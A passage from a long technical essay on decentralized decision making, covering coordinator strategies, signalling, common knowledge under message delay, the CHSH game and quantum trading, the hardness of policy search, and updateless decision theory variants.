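Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, solve such problems by imagining a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each step, the coordinator gives every site a prescription, which is a rule that maps the site's private data to an act, and the site applies it. The coordinator doesn't need to exist, because every site has the common information and can work out all the prescriptions itself.

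They prove that nothing is lost this way, because every joint policy for the sites corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The coordinator is a single decision maker with perfect memory, so standard methods for one decision maker apply. It only has to track a probability distribution over the state of the world and the sites' private data, given the common information. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) traces earlier variants of the method to models with particular patterns of sharing, such as sites that report only at fixed intervals.

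In the smallest example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each must output a bit. Each controller has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, so there are 256 joint policies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, a controller has four possible rules from its private bit to its output, so the coordinator has 16 pairs of rules to compare, or 32 across both values.

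The coordinator therefore updates on the common information and chooses a policy for how each site should respond to its private data. Updating on the common information is safe for the same reason as in the farmer's barometer case. The coordinator can't update on the private data too, because the best act for one site depends on what the other sites would do after observations that site can't see. Once the policy is fixed, each site's act maximises expected utility given everything that site knows. *Distributed Decisions* defines a distributed Bayesian agent by this property.

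Updating on an observation isn't always safe, even when every site shares it. If Omega showed its coin to every site before asking for $100, the result would be common information, and a coordinator who conditioned on it would refuse to pay. Nayyar and colleagues exclude Omega's game by assuming that costs depend only on the state of the world and the controllers' actions.

Distance affects the policy by determining how much of each site's data is private. The essay *far coordination* considers how a civilisation could coordinate with a colony around another star, and one of its approaches uses copies with the same initial values and decision algorithms as the originals. If the colony is ten light years away and both sides report continuously, they share everything recorded up to ten years ago. Copies on both sides can derive the same pair of prescriptions from that record, such as "if your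 harvests have failed since then, stop building ships". But neither side can base its actions on the other's harvests from the past decade.

Private data also increases the number of possible prescriptions. With one binary observation per step and a delay of s steps, a site can have 2^s different private histories. For a binary act, it therefore has 2^(2^s) possible prescriptions, or 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 as the delay rises from one step to four. With two sites and a four-step delay, the coordinator has more than four billion pairs of prescriptions to choose from at every step.

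The sites can reduce the work by replacing the old common record with the coordinator's probability distribution, but only if they all do so together. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one site's rule still used details of the full record, the others might need those details to predict what that site will do. A site that improves only its own rule, while treating the others' rules as fixed, may never discover that all of them could have ignored the details.

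### Acts that carry information

A site that can't send a message in time may still communicate through its actions. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Hans Witsenhausen, 1968) gives the classic example. A quantity x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x exactly and may shift it by any amount u, for a penalty of k²u². The second controller sees the shifted quantity with added noise of standard deviation 1 and has to guess its value, for a penalty equal to the squared error.

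With a single controller that remembers everything, problems built from these ingredients have linear solutions. Witsenhausen proved that with two controllers a nonlinear policy can beat every linear one. Take σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If the first controller does nothing and the second scales its reading in the best way, the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.96, and no other pair of linear rules does noticeably better. Now suppose that the first controller moves x to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average cost of the shift is

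0.04 × 50 × (1 − √(2/π)) ≈ 0.40.

The second controller only has to distinguish 5 from −5 through noise of size 1, so it almost never fails. The total cost is therefore about 0.40, less than half the cost that linear rules achieve. Later numerical searches used more than two target values and reduced the cost to about 0.167.

The first controller accepts the cost of shifting x partly to make x easier for the second to read. Control theorists call this signalling. It also makes the best policy hard to find, because how the first controller should move x depends on how the second will read it, and vice versa. The cost is not a convex function of the two rules, so Radner's theorem doesn't apply, and controllers who take turns improving their own rules can get stuck on a policy that isn't the best one.

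The difficulty would disappear if the first controller could send x to the second before the guess. The first would leave x alone, the second would guess x exactly, and the cost would be zero. More generally, a team has a partially nested information structure if, whenever one member's act affects what another observes, the second member also knows whatever the first knew when acting. Nayyar and colleagues report that for teams with this structure, linear systems, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, some linear rule (up to an added constant) is the best of all rules.

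Michael Rotkowitz and Sanjay Lall studied linear systems made of several parts, each with its own controller, where physical effects and messages both take time to travel between parts. They showed that finding the best linear controller is a convex problem if a message between any two parts arrives no later than the effects of an act, and relaying it through a third part is never quicker than sending it directly. Standard methods can then solve the problem, and a search that keeps improving the controller won't get stuck at an inferior one.

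Ideal light-speed messages would always meet this condition, because no physical effect travels faster than light. By the time a distant act could affect a site's observations, the site would already have received a full account of what the distant site knew. Spacelike separated sites can't affect each other's observations. In this idealised case, no site would have a reason to signal through its acts.

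Real links fall short of this, though often by too little to matter. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 kilometres per second, while a pressure wave in a water main travels at roughly one kilometre per second. The two pumping stations could therefore warn each other long before pumping at one affected the other. In financial markets, the delay can matter. According to *Quantum Telepathy* (2026), the data centres of the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ are 56.3 kilometres apart, which light covers in 188 microseconds. A signal through a perfectly straight fibre would take about 282 microseconds. If a rival reacts to a server's trade and reports it by radio, the effects of the trade can reach the other exchange before the server's own message does.

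A site's message can already be on its way while the site deliberates before acting, so slow deliberation gives the message a head start. Time spent encoding the message or waiting for a free line shortens that head start.

Limited bandwidth is a more serious problem because the delay can grow without limit. Suppose a site's sensor produces 10 megabits per second and its link carries 1 megabit per second. After an hour the site has collected 36,000 megabits, which take ten hours to send, so the newest reading arrives at least nine hours late however fast the signal travels. The site has to compress its data or leave some out, and it may again be worth signalling the omitted data through its acts.

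### Agreeing on a moment to act

So far, each message has taken a known time to arrive. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed that much changes when the delay is uncertain. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

In one example, a message from one machine to another arrives either instantly or after a short time ε, and it has no timestamp. The sender can be sure after ε that the message has arrived. But the receiver must allow that the message was sent only that instant, so it has to wait another ε to be sure that the sender is sure. The message may have taken ε to arrive, so the sender can't be sure that the receiver has reached this point until 2ε after sending. Each further level of knowledge takes another ε, so the machines never reach common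 knowledge that the message arrived, even though the uncertainty about timing is tiny and no message gets lost.

If both machines have exact clocks and the message includes the time it was sent, the difficulty disappears, because the message's contents become common knowledge ε after that time. The machines can then act together at a time specified in the message.

Messages that may be lost are a worse problem than delayed ones. In the Two Generals problem, two armies will win only if they attack together, and messengers between them may be captured. As Borrill summarises the result, no finite number of unreliable messages can guarantee common knowledge. Whoever sent the last message can't know whether it arrived, and an acknowledgement would be a new last message with the same problem.

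Maximising expected utility doesn't require such a guarantee, however. Suppose two sites get 1 if both choose A and nothing if they choose differently. If both choose B, they get 2 on good days, which are half of all days, and nothing on bad days. Only the first site can see which kind of day it is. Without messages, they can average at most 1. Now suppose the first site chooses B and sends a message on good days, and chooses A on bad days, while the second chooses B only if it receives a message. If 99 per cent of messages get through, the sites average 1.98 on good days and 1 on bad days, or 1.49 overall.

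Requiring an acknowledgement before the first site switches would lower the good-day average to about 1.97. The sites would still choose different letters about 1 per cent of the time, now because the acknowledgement was lost, and both would stay with A another 1 per cent of the time. The generals' problem is insoluble only if coordination must never fail. Sending the original message twice instead, with independent chances of loss, raises the average to 1.9998.

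Engineers use known limits on delay in much the same way. *Logical Time for Reactive Software* (Lohstroh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes sites whose clocks differ by at most E and whose messages take at most L to arrive. A site whose clock has passed t + E + L without an update stamped t can conclude that none is coming. If E is 1 millisecond and L is 40, the site has to wait until its clock is just over 41 milliseconds past t, and the absence of a message is then as informative as a message would be. Google's global database Spanner relies on this principle. The method works only while both limits hold. If one fails, the stamp on a late message will show it, but the site may already have acted.

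In databases, "consistency" has another meaning, replica consistency, which is agreement between copies of stored data, so that every site reports the same balance for the same account at the same logical time. It reduces availability, since a program has to wait before it can safely read the balance. Lohstroh and colleagues note that allowing one copy to lag behind another shortens the wait. If the link between sites fails, a system that must still answer every request can't guarantee that every answer reflects the latest change. This is the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer conjectured and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002.

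Identical records don't guarantee consistent choices, since the two offices that split their shared budget could have had identical records. Sites can also act well together while their records differ. Suppose two cash machines serve an account containing $100 and the link between them fails. If both pay out $100, they overdraw the account, and if both refuse, the customer can't get her money. A policy made beforehand could let each machine pay out up to $50 during a failure. Each machine's balance would omit the other's payments, but together they could never overdraw the account. A customer who needed $80 would have to visit both machines.

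### A game that local policies cannot always win

No policy of this kind can guarantee success at every task. The simplest counterexample is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games* (Li, Kikura and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its standard example. Two sites each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and must answer with a bit before any message can arrive from the other site. They win if their answers match, unless both inputs are 1, in which case their answers must differ.

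| First input | Second input | Answers must | If both always answer 0 | With shared entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Match | Win | 85.4% |
| 0 | 1 | Match | Win | 85.4% |
| 1 | 0 | Match | Win | 85.4% |
| 1 | 1 | Differ | Lose | 85.4% |

If both sites always answer 0, they win three times in four, and no pre-agreed policy does better. Let a₀ and a₁ be the first site's answers to inputs 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ the second site's. To win every time, the sites would need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁ and a₁ = b₀, which makes all four answers equal. But they would also need a₁ and b₁ to differ to win when both inputs are 1, so any policy loses in at least one of the four equally likely cases. Tossing a shared coin to choose between policies can't raise the average, because each policy wins at most three times in four.

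The limit also applies to exact copies of one program. Logical dependence lets each copy know the other's whole rule, but not the bit the other has received. The best joint policy for two updateless agents therefore wins 75 per cent of the time, the same as for any other pair.

Quantum mechanics allows more. Before they separate, the sites can prepare a pair of entangled particles and each take one. In a suitable state, if the sites measure their particles at two angles, the results agree with a probability equal to the squared cosine of the difference between the angles. Let the first site measure at 0° on input 0 and at 45° on input 1, and let the second use 22.5° and −22.5°. The angles differ by 22.5° in the three cases where the answers should match, and by 67.5° in the case where they should differ. The sites then win in every case with probability

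cos² 22.5° = (1 + 1/√2)/2 ≈ 0.854.

No other quantum strategy does better. This one sends no information between the sites, because each site gets 0 and 1 equally often whatever the other site measures. The policy can use the entangled pair as a physical resource, just as it might use a shared coin. The measurement angle is one of the acts that the policy prescribes, and the result is one more local observation.

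### When waiting is worth the delay

If the sites are allowed to communicate, they can win every time with one message. The first site always answers 0 and sends its input to the second. If the second site's input is 0, it can answer 0 immediately, because the answers must match whatever the first site's input is. If its input is 1, it has to wait for the message and then answers with the first site's input.

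The second site therefore waits in half of the rounds. Answering 0 immediately in those rounds would win half the time, so waiting is worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than half the value of a win. With entanglement, the sites already win 85.4 per cent of the time without waiting. The message then adds only 0.146 wins per round, or 0.293 for each round in which the second site waits, so the loss from the delay has to be less than 29.3 per cent of the value of a win.

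Often the cost of waiting is that the prize shrinks. Suppose the value of a win halves with every interval h until the later answer, and the message takes time L. The policy that waits when necessary is then worth, on average,

½ + ½ × 2^(−L/h)

of an immediate win. This exceeds 0.75 if L is less than h, and exceeds 0.854 if L is less than half of h. For two sites 188 microseconds apart at the speed of light, the comparison looks like this.

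| Time in which the prize halves | Act at once | Act at once, with entanglement | Wait when necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µs | 0.750 | 0.854 | 0.636 |
| 300 µs | 0.750 | 0.854 | 0.824 |
| 1,000 µs | 0.750 | 0.854 | 0.939 |

If the halving time is between 188 and 376 microseconds, the sites should wait for the message only if they lack entanglement. If it is longer, waiting for the message beats both alternatives. Li and colleagues stress that practical links are slower than light, so the relevant L is usually larger. With a fibre delay of 282 microseconds, the thresholds become 282 and 563 microseconds. If the deadline comes before the message can arrive, the sites must act without it.

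Ding and colleagues place three sites in a row with equal gaps, so the middle site hears from both ends in half the time the ends need to hear from each other. In games where only the parity of the three answers matters, the team can then win whenever winning is possible. The ends answer 0, and the middle site, which knows all three inputs, gives the answer that makes the parity right. A team that can choose where to make its last decision can therefore halve its wait.

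Communication between two sites can make entanglement more useful or less, depending on the game. In one of Ding and colleagues' games, the sites win if the parity of their answers equals s₁(s₂ ⊕ s₃), where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the input bits and ⊕ is addition modulo 2. Without communication, the best classical and quantum strategies both win 75 per cent of the time. If the first two sites can talk, they can work out s₁s₂ between them, which leaves a CHSH game with the third site. Entanglement then raises the chance of winning to 85.4 per cent, while classical strategies stay at 75. In another of their games, the target parity is s₁s₂, and the same communication lets a classical strategy win every time.

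### Testing the idea on market data

Trading has become the main example in this literature because trading servers act within microseconds. *Quantum Telepathy* describes two servers at different exchanges that must respond to signals about whether two stocks are moving together. If the signals are uniformly random and both servers must see a signal before concluding that the correlation has flipped, their problem is exactly the CHSH game. The paper claims that existing technology could deliver the quantum advantage.

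That depends on whether real markets have payoffs like these. In *Testing Quantum Advantage in High-Frequency Trading with Market-Derived Nonlocal Games*, Zhu, Pankovich and colleagues (2026) derived the game from historical order records instead of choosing it in advance. The records covered three stocks on twenty volatile days between August 2024 and March 2026. Two simulated agents each watched a pair of exchanges for price differences, with one exchange in common. Zhu and colleagues replayed the records under every combination of "trade" and "don't trade" to estimate how often each pair of inputs occurred and what each pair of acts would have earned. They then calculated the best result any pre-agreed policy could achieve and an upper limit on what entanglement could add.

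The results showed no clear difference between the two. When both agents bought or sold the same stock, they interfered with each other, which cost up to about $2.60 each time. But the estimated benefit of trading different stocks was only about one cent, and with payoffs like these, a simple local rule already does as well as the agents can.

To find conditions in which entanglement would help, they altered both the records and the payoffs. On one day's record they added 1,862 artificial rounds to 359 real ones, paid the agents an extra $50 for trading different stocks, and charged them $200 for each collision. The entangled strategy then earned 8 per cent more than the best classical one. When the extra payment was $1, entanglement gave no advantage at any penalty they tried. They simulated the quantum correlations on an ordinary computer and set exchange fees to zero. All the contributors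 work for IonQ, which builds quantum computers, so they had little reason to look for the negative result on the real data.

Their set-up also shows that entangled sites still need clocks. Each agent has to know which of its stored particles is entangled with which particle at the other site, so the agents divide the day into windows in advance and use one pair per window. If two signals from the same price movement fall on opposite sides of a window boundary, the agents measure particles from different pairs. With windows of 100 milliseconds and signals 188 microseconds apart, this happens about 0.2 per cent of the time. Longer windows make this mismatch rarer, but an agent can use its particle only once per window, so it misses more of the later opportunities.

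The hardware isn't ready either. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments that linked quantum memories over 35 kilometres of fibre but did not reach the necessary rates. Li and colleagues propose a design that would support 8,000 decisions per second, each taking about a microsecond, over a 50-kilometre network. They also warn that a market may change before the advantage shows. Over 100 independent rounds of the CHSH game, entangled sites can expect about ten more wins than classical ones, but by chance they would finish level or behind roughly 4 per cent of the time. A team that maximises expected utility doesn't need proof of the advantage before using it, but it needs some reason to believe it is still playing the same game.

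## How separated sites could compute and revise the policy

So far, we have assumed that somebody has already found a joint policy for the sites. UDT1.1 makes the same assumption, since it follows the best policy, f*, but includes no method of finding it in a reasonable time. If the sites have to search for a policy separately, they may settle on different ones, and one site may discover a fault in the shared prior years before it can tell the others.

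### The cost of the search

Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two acts. It could see any of 2^10 = 1,024 sequences, and a policy assigns an act to each, so there are 2^1024 policies, or about 1.8 × 10^308. If the value of each assignment doesn't depend on the others, as it didn't for the farmer, the agent can settle them one at a time with 1,024 comparisons. If it does, there may be no shortcut. For example, an environment could reward exactly one policy and punish all the others equally, so each failed attempt would rule out only the policy tried.

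Dividing the observations between two sites shortens the list. If each site has five observations, it has 2^32 possible rules, so there are 2^64 pairs of rules. A computer that tested a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years to test them all. But the easy method no longer works, because the best entry for one site now depends on the other site's rule.

A colouring puzzle shows how hard this can be. The task is to colour each town in a road network red, green or blue so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. Suppose two sites are each given the name of a town and must answer with a colour. If both receive the same town, their answers must match, and if a road joins their towns, their answers must differ. The first requirement forces both sites to assign the same colour to each town, and the second makes that assignment a solution to the puzzle. So a joint policy that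 never fails exists exactly when the network has a valid colouring. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no such method is known.

In 1986 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem with two controllers is also NP-complete, which explained why attempts to solve it by computer had failed. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues (2002) studied teams that act repeatedly, over a limited number of steps, in a world that their actions change. Adding a second decision maker makes these problems much harder.

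| Who decides | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| One decision maker who sees the whole state | Solvable in polynomial time |
| One decision maker who sees part of it | PSPACE-complete, probably exponential time |
| Two decision makers who each see part of it | NEXP-complete, probably doubly exponential time |

Problems in the last row have no polynomial-time solution, whether or not P equals NP. These results describe the hardest cases, and many useful problems are easier. The two pumping stations, for example, approach their team optimum after a few exchanges.

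Finding a valid solution to the colouring problem may take ages, but anyone can check one by looking at each road. Likewise, a site that finds a better joint policy for this kind of game can send it to the others, and they can confirm that it scores higher without repeating the search. This check doesn't rule out the existence of an even better policy.

### One prior, different calculations

Two sites can disagree about the best policy even if they have the same prior, the same program and the same observations. A faster computer at one site is enough, because the sites then differ in their logical uncertainty.

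Suppose two sites get 1 if both choose A. If both choose B, they get 2 if the trillionth decimal digit of pi is below 4, and nothing otherwise. They get nothing if they choose differently. Before calculating the digit, each site thinks there is a 0.4 probability that it is below 4, so B is worth 0.8 and both choose A. Now suppose the faster site can calculate the digit before the deadline and the slower one can't. If the faster site acts on the result, it switches to B whenever the digit is below 4, and the sites then get nothing. Their average payoff falls from 1 to 0.6. If both had time to calculate the digit, the average would be 1.4.

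The digit therefore works like a private observation, even though its value is the same everywhere. The faster site does better to ignore the digit until the slower site has had time to compute it or receive the result.

A simple remedy is for both sites to stop thinking after the same number of computing steps and use whatever policy they have reached. The limit has to be in steps, not seconds. If choosing the policy takes 10^12 steps, a machine that performs a billion per second finishes in 17 minutes, and one that performs a million per second takes nearly 12 days. Both reach the same policy, provided the slower one finishes before it has to act. But with this remedy, the sites can't use anything they would have learned by thinking longer.

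### A brief calculation that governs a longer one

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a way to keep the benefit of further thought. His scheme uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The inductor treats these probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade, and adjusts the prices so that no trader can exploit it indefinitely.

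The inductor first runs for a short time, f(n), and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs for the full time, n, and the chosen policy takes the resulting better beliefs as input and returns an act. If f is the natural logarithm, for example, an inductor that will run for a million rounds would choose its policy after about 14.

The scheme handles a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd, instead of a coin. The agent knows the digit by the time it has to answer, but it chose its policy while the digit was still uncertain, when paying looked better. So it pays, as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in the first f(n) rounds.

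Demski's scheme also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can calculate exactly what the predictor will do, and if it treats the result as settled, it takes both boxes. Under the scheme, the agent chooses its policy before it can do this calculation. If the choice is quick enough for the predictor to follow, the predictor responds to the policy, so the agent does best by choosing to take one box.

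The result depends heavily on f. If the agent chooses its policy too early, its beliefs are nonsense, and if it chooses too late, it already knows the facts it should have ignored. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it offers no principle for finding the right moment. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggests adding an intermediate stage, so that the shortest calculation decides how a longer one will choose the policy. Martín Soto replies that extra stages can help in particular cases but leave the same trade-off. To know exactly which facts to ignore, the agent would have to think about them first, unless it happened to start with a suitable prior.

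A second weakness appears in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. It sometimes acts at random in order to learn, and if it crosses during one of these experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only as an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and the conclusion would be true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this conditional can also prove that crossing leads to 0. It then stays put and gets 5, when it could have crossed safely for 10. A slower-growing f only postpones the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment.

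Separated sites have to share f. Suppose one site chooses its policy after 1,000 steps and the other after 10,000, and that the digit Omega uses takes 5,000 steps to calculate. If the digit is the unlucky one, the first site pays and the second refuses, even though their programs are otherwise identical. Demski expected agents with different f to interact very differently from agents with the same f, but he didn't know how.

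Sharing f is not enough either, because the policy's input is whatever a site believes after its full thinking time, and a faster site will have reached more conclusions. A joint policy has to treat each site's later conclusions as private data, as the coordinator treated recent observations when reports were delayed. In the game with the digit of pi, the faster site would have to choose A under this policy even after working out that B would yield 2.

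### Which earlier self to follow

*UDT1.01*, a series of posts that a researcher writing as Diffractor began in 2024, starts from the fact that an agent can't plan for everything it will learn. The farmer can list the possible barometer readings in advance, but not every estimate she will produce while working out how good her policies are. If she tried to plan her response to each estimate, she would need a larger table, and filling it in would produce more estimates.

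*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post in the series, explains that versions of an agent with a shared plan can work at cross-purposes after making different unplanned observations, because they can then disagree about how their acts affect one another. The agent therefore needs a rule for whose beliefs to use, and the rule in the post depends on which effect of an act is being considered.

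| Effect of the act | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On its own future | Its present beliefs |
| On its past, through a prediction of the act | Those of the past self that expected the act to affect it |
| On branches that did not occur | Those of the latest self that did not yet know which branch would occur |

The agent chooses the latest such self because that self knew the most. An earlier self would have been content to leave the decision until later, and a self that already knew the outcome would have seen no reason to care about the other branches. The agent makes one correction when its past self expected later selves to misjudge the special power of an early commitment.

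This partly answers the puzzle about No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused Omega. If Omega explains the game before tossing the coin, the agent's latest self that didn't know the result had already met Omega, and by that self's beliefs the agent should pay. In Nesov's original case, however, the agent hears of the game and the result together. Its latest self that didn't know the result had never heard of Omega, so the answer again depends on how likely that self thought each being was.

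An agent can usually do better by deciding later, because a later choice can respond to more information. If this were always true, following a past self would be simplest. The post identifies two exceptions. The agent may face an opponent that can see a commitment made now but isn't clever enough to predict the agent's later choice, or the future self's estimates may be predictably wrong.

UDT1.01 also saves computation by summarising the other branches instead of tracking each one. The idea comes from Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that plan for the worst of a set of possible environments. When such an agent observes something, it updates its beliefs and keeps two numbers: the prior probability of reaching this situation, and the expected utility contributed by all the cases where the agent doesn't reach it. The farmer who sees her barometer fall would keep 0.38 and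 a cost of 1.8. She can then multiply an updated cost by 0.38 and add 1.8 to get the total for a whole policy.

An agent that records how each situation affects every other needs roughly |A| × |O|^(2n) numbers, where |A| is the number of acts, |O| is the number of possible observations at each step, and n is the number of steps. With two acts and ten binary observations, that is about 2.1 million. If past selves record only how each future act affects their own expected utility, the total falls to about |A| × |O|^n, or 2,048, though it still doubles with every extra observation. The post suggests grouping similar situations together but gives no principled way to do so.

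The result was not a working algorithm at that stage, because Diffractor could not plug a logical inductor into it. It also assumes a single line of past selves, but two sites that exchange messages may have no single latest state in common. If each site thinks for a while and then sends the other its conclusions, both sites have both earlier states in their past, and neither state came before the other. The sites can easily combine the observations in their records, but a rule for following the latest common self would also need a way to combine two sets of half-finished estimates.

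### When the prior left something out

An agent may also discover a possibility it had never considered. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin argue that the usual updateless instruction gives poor guidance here, because a prior can't weigh a hypothesis the agent hasn't thought of. Their agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility, then judges its commitments by the revised prior.

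In Macé and colleagues' example, Alice becomes aware that a predictor she faces may be "Crazy". We can fill in the case with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, each loses 20. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will go straight, and goes straight if it foresees that she will swerve. She commits to going straight even if she sees the predictor do the same, because she expects this commitment to earn her 3.

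Then she realises that some predictors never swerve. Suppose her revised prior gives this type a probability c. Holding her course is worth 3(1 − c) − 20c = 3 − 23c, while giving way is worth 1 against either type. If c is 0.2, holding her course is worth −1.6, so she should drop her commitment. If c is 0.05, it is worth 1.85, so she should keep her commitment. She should keep it even when she sees a predictor refusing to swerve, and so learns that it is Crazy and that she is about to crash. An agent that fully updated would give way at that point, and ordinary predictors would foresee this and never swerve for it.

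An open-minded agent therefore gets the benefit of new ideas without giving up every commitment that turns out badly. But it is hard to decide what probability the agent "should have had" for something it had never thought of. If Alice hears of the Crazy type from someone who profits when she gives way, she needs to avoid giving that type too much weight. A commenter objected that an agent can't expect its future probabilities to differ from its present ones in any particular direction. The reply was that open-minded agents need not violate a version of this principle that allows for growing awareness.

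*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a case that makes strict updatelessness look expensive. Omega keeps returning to ask for money because of the same coin toss. With Nesov's payoffs, and a separate $10,000 at stake in the other branch each time, paying is better by $4,950 in expectation on every visit. After 50 visits the agent has paid $5,000, and its policy is to keep paying. According to LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, UDT "in some senses, does not learn". The open-minded version allows some probabilities to change without a full update.

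This leaves a wide range of possible agents between UDT1.1 and one that updates on everything. An agent that knew every use it would have for a fact could decide separately whether to use it in each case. For example, it could agree to pay Omega regardless of what a certain digit of pi turned out to be, and still use that digit to win a quiz. An agent that doesn't know which situations lie ahead has to guess whether learning a fact will help it more than it hurts.

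### Committing before learning

Learning is most harmful when two agents with different goals can predict each other. In Chicken, an agent that waits to see what the other will do, and then responds as best it can, gives the other a reason to hold its course. Merely thinking about the other agent can have the same effect, since the agent may conclude that the other won't give way and so plan to swerve. It therefore has a reason to commit to holding its course before it thinks any further. If both agents reason like this, both commit and they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 and called it the commitment races problem.

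Suppose each driver can commit to holding its course without first considering the other, or can think and then respond. A driver that responds swerves if the other has committed, and two drivers that both respond both swerve. If the other driver commits early with probability r, committing early is worth

3(1 − r) − 20r = 3 − 23r,

while responding is worth 2(1 − r) + r = 2 − r. Committing is better if r is below 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. So a crash can follow from two confident priors, each of which says that the other driver will probably be reasonable.

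The calculation changes if the drivers know that they run the same program. If each commits with probability r, using independent random numbers, each gets 2 − 22r² on average. This is highest at r = 0, so neither ever commits. Logical dependence removes the race between exact copies, but not between agents that reason differently or haven't yet worked out how alike they are.

Agents can be in a commitment race at any distance, because the race depends on what each has worked out and requires no signal between them. Two spacelike separated drivers have no agreed order of commitment, but either can still stop thinking early, and the other can still predict this.

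Defenders of updateless choice have answered that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, which is right if the agent already has its policy. Such an agent responds to anything it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so no discovery can harm it unless someone is punishing it for knowing. But an agent still looking for a policy has to think about its opponents to evaluate the candidates, and what it works out in the process can change which policy it picks.

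Another reply is that commitments help only if others can predict them. An agent could make itself hard to predict, for example by letting its choice depend on an obscure detail of its own past. That protects it from an opponent with limited computing power, but the agent also loses the gains from being predictable, such as a lift out of the desert. Agents that stake everything on an early guess may also lose so much in crashes that more cautious agents outlast them. But cautious agents may lose most of their resources by giving way. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often such contests arise and how bad the crashes are.

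Sites that share a single payoff cannot gain at each other's expense by committing first, but they can still do damage by changing the policy separately.

### Correcting a policy across ten light years

Suppose two settlements, East and West, are ten light years apart and follow a joint policy. In year 0, East discovers an error in the prior used to compute the policy. East sends the correction at once, but West can't receive it before year 10. Whether East should depart from the policy in the meantime depends on how a change on one side affects the joint result. Here are two invented cases, with yearly payoffs evaluated under the corrected prior.

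| | Neither changes | Only East changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint project | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| An unsafe reactor at each settlement | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Both settlements will have switched by year 10, whatever East does now. Over the ten years before that, keeping to the policy on the joint project earns 10 and departing from it earns nothing, so East should continue with the inferior project until West can switch too. With the reactors, keeping to the policy loses 40 and departing from it loses 20, so East should shut down its reactor immediately. If the yearly payoffs stay constant, a longer delay increases the difference between the options in both cases but doesn't change either answer.

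But West may have found the same error on its own. Let s be the probability that West finds an error in the same year that East does, and suppose that West otherwise learns of it only from the message. If both settlements follow the rule "change as soon as you find an error", the joint project earns an average of 3s a year until the message arrives. If both follow the rule "wait for the message", it earns 1 a year. Changing at once is therefore better if s is above one third. s may be close to one for an error in a calculation that both settlements run on similar machines, but it is close to zero for an error that shows up only on East's instruments.

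Whether East can depart from the original policy and still follow UDT1.1 depends on what went wrong. If the founders miscalculated which policy was best by their prior, correcting the mistake brings East closer to UDT1.1, which always recommended the other policy. If the prior gave zero probability to something that has since happened, all policies that differ only in what they prescribe for that event have the same expected utility under that prior. The case is harder if the prior gave the right possibilities the wrong weights, because the old policy is still best by that prior. UDT1.1 then requires East to continue, and East can depart only by adopting a different prior, as an open-minded agent would.

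UDT1.01 is a little more flexible because it treats past commitments as considerations to weigh rather than absolute rules. Stakes far higher than a past self expected can outweigh a promise made for ordinary circumstances. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* compares this to a promise strong enough to hold when a life is at stake but not when the whole world is. This flexibility suits the reactor, though two settlements that weigh the stakes differently will break their promises at different times.

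Founders who expect to have made mistakes can include a revision procedure in the policy. For example, a correction sent in year t could take effect at both settlements in year t + 10, so that both have it by the date it applies. If two corrections cross in transit, the settlements can apply them in order of dispatch, with a fixed order for ties, so they are always on the same version. A rule that requires both to agree takes longer. If East proposes a change in year 0, West can't consent before year 10, and East can't learn of West's consent before year 20. The policy could also let either settlement act alone in emergencies like the reactor emergency, where its change helps whatever the other does.

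### Merging different credences

The settlements may also come to hold different credences (degrees of belief), either because they never shared a prior or because each has revised it. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) show in *Groupthink* that a group that repeatedly averages its members' credences can accept bets that guarantee a loss, even though averaging seems fair.

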